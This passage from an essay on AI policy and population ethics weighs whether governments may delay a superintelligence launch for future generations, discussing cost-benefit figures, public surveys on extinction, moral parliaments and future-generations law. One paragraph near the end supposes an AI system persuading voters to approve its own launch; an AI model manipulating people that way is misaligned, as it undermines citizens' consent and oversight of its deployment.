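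Cluelessness of this kind weakens the impersonal case for a particular safety policy, but not the view that safety matters more than speed. It weakens the impersonal case for speed at least as much, because that case depends on predictions about whether progress brings humanity's end closer and whether governments will spend their new wealth on protection. The benefits of faster research to people now alive are easier to foresee. But those people would also die in a catastrophe, so they too need to know whether faster research makes one more likely.

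Uncertainty about irreversible choices can be a reason to keep options open. Freeman and Groom recommend that governments handle "extinction or lock-in" with real options methods, which put a value on being able to decide later with better information, instead of a standard discount rate. A short pause that expires automatically has some of this value, because a government can still launch the technology afterwards but can't reverse a disastrous launch. A patient's death during the pause is also irreversible, so the method doesn't always favour waiting.

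## Whether governments may decide on impersonal grounds

In the main example of the launch model, the best wait is 39 years from the impersonal standpoint and nine and a half years for people now alive. Even if the impersonal standpoint is right, it doesn't follow that a government may impose the longer wait on the people it would make worse off.

### Consent and people who cannot vote

A government gets its authority from its citizens, who pay taxes and obey laws partly in return for protection. A citizen may give up her own chance of a cure for the sake of people in the distant future, but a minister isn't entitled to give it up for her. On this view, a government is like a trustee, who manages a fund for its beneficiaries and may not donate it to a better cause.

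One reply is that future people cannot vote. Even if every voter agreed to bury toxic waste where it would poison people in three hundred years, their agreement would not make it acceptable, just as it would not if they voted to dump the waste on a neighbouring country. This is a good reason for governments to avoid harming later generations, but a weaker reason to ensure that there are any, because people who never exist have no interests for a vote to override, unless we think existence would have benefited them.

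The appeal to consent doesn't favour speed either. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligence, she shares the risk without agreeing to it. A fast launch and a long delay both impose something serious on people who would refuse it, so a government that needed everyone's consent could do neither.

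Another reply is that existing voters care about what happens after they die. This was part of Habryka's dispute with Bostrom over the timing paper. Bostrom said that public decisions usually rest on a much narrower basis than either standpoint, since voters and governments care relatively little even about people now alive in other countries. Habryka answered that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste, and he was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to lead happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for the present population than on nuclear waste and climate change, and that by leaving large debts they may take more from later generations than they give.

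Both could be right, because a politician can find extinction dreadful and still spend little on preventing it. What governments usually do is poor evidence of what they are permitted to do. But if voters care about the future, a government that acts on their concern is serving them, and the trustee objection no longer applies, provided the government goes no further than the strength of their concern justifies.

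### What living citizens should pay for their own sake

Governments could do a great deal to prevent extinction without appealing to the interests of future people. Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, they put the chance of one in the next century at 17 per cent or more. On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

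Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme of vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit as follows:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
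2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. Agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth about $517 billion.

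The programme is therefore worth its cost even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of half a percentage point, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit to Americans is over $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest figure is the reduction in risk, which is a judgement. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence equally well, and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the programme must lower the risk by about 0.08 points for its benefits to living Americans to match its cost, so there is little room for error. The case for the AI research alone is much stronger, because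 the research costs at most $10 billion and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.002 points.

This calculation applies to spending and is much less informative about delay. On Shulman and Thornley's projections, about 21 million Americans now alive will die of other causes in the next decade, or roughly 180,000 a month. If a technology would have prevented those deaths, a month's delay would lead to about as many American deaths as 0.1 percentage points of risk. Cost-benefit analysis for people now alive can justify a large safety budget, but the length of a pause still depends on the considerations in Bostrom's timing models.

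Shulman and Thornley reject a policy that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. Such a policy might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Shulman and Thornley call it democratically unacceptable, by which they mean it is not feasible, because a government that adopted it would lose the support of most citizens and could not sustain it. They add that there are also moral objections to imposing such a policy, and that people who care about the distant future have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

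Shulman and Thornley leave a modest role for impersonal concern. Some projects, such as refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild, do little for the living but would help humanity recover. They argue that a government should fund these to the extent that citizens will pay for them out of moral conviction. American agencies have counted such willingness to pay before, for example when the Department of Justice considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, that justifies spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. In their view, anyone who wants more should persuade the public, not lobby in private for more than the public will support.

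They also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one. They argue that the best safety measures already pass the cost-benefit test and that each further measure achieves less. For example, if safer laboratories and early detection would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first one adopted removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. This argument is plausible for budgets but less so for the timing of a dangerous technology, where the two standpoints can recommend waits that differ by decades.

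### How people judge extinction

If governments may act on citizens' concern for the future, surveys can indicate how strong that concern is. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison of two disasters on members of the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit's smaller war kills 99 per cent, but the researchers chose 80 so that recovery would seem plausible.) Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. Those who chose the difference between the second and third regard extinction as uniquely bad.

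Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to one of five versions of the question. The table gives the share of those with the expected ranking who judged extinction uniquely bad:

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
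| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

When most people consider extinction, they apparently think first about the victims. More of them notice that the loss is permanent when extinction comes through sterilisation, so that nobody is killed, or when the victims are animals, though the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. They also care a great deal about how good the future would be. By contrast, among 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, large majorities found extinction uniquely bad whether or not they were told that the future would be a utopia.

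The results suggest that many people have an impersonal concern that they seldom think about. They don't show that the public takes a person-affecting standpoint, because a person who did so consistently would not change her answer on hearing that people born centuries later will be happy. The results also don't show how much people would give up for this impersonal concern, and the final version describes a better future than anyone can promise.

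Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Caviola and colleagues (2022) found more agreement in the nine experiments of *Population ethical intuitions*. Their participants tended to think it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. Most participants therefore don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality, although they give suffering extra weight.

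People also give different answers when they have to rank issues against each other. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63 per cent agreed. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

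A belief that extinction is unlikely does not explain why participants ranked it low. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, but said it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing it to be the top priority. Among 143 Chinese participants, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent. These thresholds are very high even if only living people count, since a 5 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives.

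Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants didn't give extinction a higher priority when comparing it with other issues. A short course in expected value, tested on 568 people, had no effect on priorities either.

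So there is public support for spending more on preventing extinction, but little sign that people would accept great sacrifices for it. These answers come much closer to supporting Shulman and Thornley's $5 a year than a delay of several decades.

### Weighting theories by how likely they are

A minister may be unsure which standpoint is right. One proposal is that she treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, she would multiply her credence in each theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true) by how good the option is according to that theory, then add up the results. She would choose the option with the highest total.

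Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that only people now alive count and has 1 per cent credence in the total view. If she waits 39 years instead of nine and a half, 8 billion people would lose about 354 years each, or 2.8 trillion life-years. If humanity would otherwise last for a million years at its present size, the extra 15 percentage points of survival would add 1,200 trillion life-years in expectation. Multiplied by her 1 per cent credence, that gain is 12 trillion, which is still larger than the loss, so she should choose the longer wait. The same is true for any credence in the total view above about a quarter of 1 per cent, or above about 1 in 400,000 if humanity would last for a billion years.

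The theory with the largest numbers therefore tends to determine the choice, even if the minister hardly believes it. Many people will see this as another form of fanaticism. The method also requires a common scale. Both theories here count life-years, but a theory about rights may have no unit comparable to life-years. One remedy is to score each theory's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Large numbers then no longer dominate, but the scores depend on which options are listed, and adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can change which option ranks highest.

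### A vote on the delay

Bostrom proposed the moral parliament in 2009 as an alternative. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. In a simple majority vote, a theory with 60 per cent of the seats would win every time. Bostrom therefore has the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives all the delegates something to gain from a compromise.

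Suppose the person-affecting standpoint has 60 seats and the total view has 40. If they can't agree, the person-affecting delegates vote for a wait of nine and a half years and the others for 39. A wait of 20 years is also on the table:

| Option | Average years left to people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 9.5 years | 899 | 80% |
| Wait 20 years | 807 | 91% |
| Wait 39 years | 545 | 95% |
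| Lottery (60% chance of 9.5 years, 40% of 39) | 757 | 86% |

Both delegations prefer 20 years to the lottery, so they agree on it. The person-affecting delegates give up some of what they would gain by winning outright, but they avoid the risk of a very long wait. Both sides prefer this compromise to the lottery as long as the person-affecting delegates hold between about a quarter and three-quarters of the seats, so the result depends much less on the minister's exact credences than the weighted sum did.

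Delegates can also trade votes on different issues. Those who care mainly about extinction might support more money for hospitals in return for refuges or a longer pause.

One weakness of the moral parliament is that someone has to decide which theories get seats and which compromises to consider. Another is that it describes how one person should make up her mind, so it gives her no authority over anyone else. A real legislature can reach a similar bargain, but citizens' votes determine its seats, which gives its decision a legitimacy that a minister's private reasoning lacks.

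### Duties that limit the pursuit of a better future

Many people believe that some acts are wrong even if they lead to the best outcome. A government may not kill patients to pay for refuges, however many future lives the refuges might save. But a duty not to harm people does not clearly favour either speed or delay. Launching a dangerous system exposes people to a risk of death they have not accepted, while banning it prevents willing developers from helping willing patients.

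The ban can be partly justified without appealing to impersonal value. Governments commonly stop people from endangering others, and a patient's right to risky treatment doesn't usually include a right to endanger her neighbours. A healthy 20-year-old can reasonably object to a launch with a 19 per cent risk of killing her, even if it raises average life expectancy. Her objection weakens as the risk falls, so it gives much less support to the last years of a very long delay, when the main beneficiaries are people who do not yet exist.

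A rule against imposing any risk at all would be absurd, since it would forbid aeroplanes from flying over houses. More moderate rules allow a government to impose a risk, or even do serious harm, if enough is at stake. But the number of future people could be so enormous that their interests would meet this condition. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, we ought to do what is nearly best for the far future, even if other duties and personal freedoms matter in ordinary cases. Their argument is most persuasive when a philanthropist chooses between two good causes, because neither choice violates anyone's rights. If it were applied to government coercion, the interests of a large enough future population could override most rights.

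Someone who wants to keep those rights could say that only the claims of people who will exist can outweigh them. A government might then restrict present citizens to save later citizens from poisoning or slavery, but not simply to increase the future population. This view fits the procreation asymmetry and has the same difficulty with extinction.

### Policies that several views can support

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a policy-maker's priorities, whatever those are now, and so avoid choosing a moral theory. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points. For example, a person has reason to support a basic income more strongly if 5 per cent of a vastly larger economy could give everyone $40,000 a year, however much she values economic equality today.

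Their resulting list of desirable features includes safety research, stable institutions and protection for digital minds. It also includes rapid progress, which they divide into eventually reaching humanity's full potential and reaching it soon enough for people now alive to benefit. They say the relative weight of these two aims depends on a person's values. The approach therefore shows that more is at stake than usual from both standpoints, but it doesn't settle how long to wait when they conflict.

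It is more helpful on how to treat the people who bear the risk. Everyone exposed to a dangerous transition, including the girl in Azerbaijan, should share in the benefits if it succeeds. Governments can't compensate her after a catastrophe, so they have to offer her enough if the transition succeeds to make up for the risk. The same reasoning suggests that governments owe something to people who lose out because of a delay. During a pause, governments might fund research on ageing or give the very ill earlier access to safe applications of AI.

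Bostrom and colleagues also recommend that a very rich future society set aside a small fraction of its wealth for values that take few resources to satisfy and that few people oppose. This would settle many disputes over resources between the standpoints, since the living could have all they need while almost everything else went to later generations. It would not settle disputes about time, because someone who dies during a pause can't share in the wealth that follows.

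Consent may become less reliable, because an AI system that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything could also win a referendum on its own launch. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agreement might count only if people had their own qualified AI advisers. A vote on whether to launch the first superintelligence would be safer if it were held before such a system could take part in the campaign.

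### What the Welsh Act and the UN Declaration require

Some public bodies already have a legal duty to consider future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to pursue sustainable development. They must seek to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. Each body must publish objectives that contribute to seven national goals, including a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives.

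The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A body that receives a recommendation must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to deal with the matter. The commissioner can't veto decisions. So the Act mainly regulates how public bodies plan and explain what they do, and leaves them to balance present needs against future ones.

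The duty doesn't rest on a strict person-affecting standpoint. A Welsh policy that used up resources and left people in 2300 unable to meet their needs would conflict with the Act's principle, even if those people would never have been born without the policy. But the principle doesn't imply that a larger population of happy people is better, or that people who are well off should become even better off. It resembles the threshold view of harm, since under it whoever lives later should have enough. The goal of a thriving language goes a little further, because meeting it requires that there be future people to speak the language.

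The UN's member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to their Pact for the Future. It commits them to safeguarding the needs and interests of future generations and to making more use of evidence and foresight in planning. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, so no court can enforce it, and it doesn't specify how much present people should sacrifice. A government could cite the Pact's warning of growing existential risks to support international agreements on dangerous technology.

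Neither text says that it is good to create additional happy people. Both assume that there will be future generations and call on governments to treat them well. A government that wanted to postpone a life-saving technology for 39 years could cite the Act or the Declaration as a reason to take later generations seriously, but neither requires the postponement.
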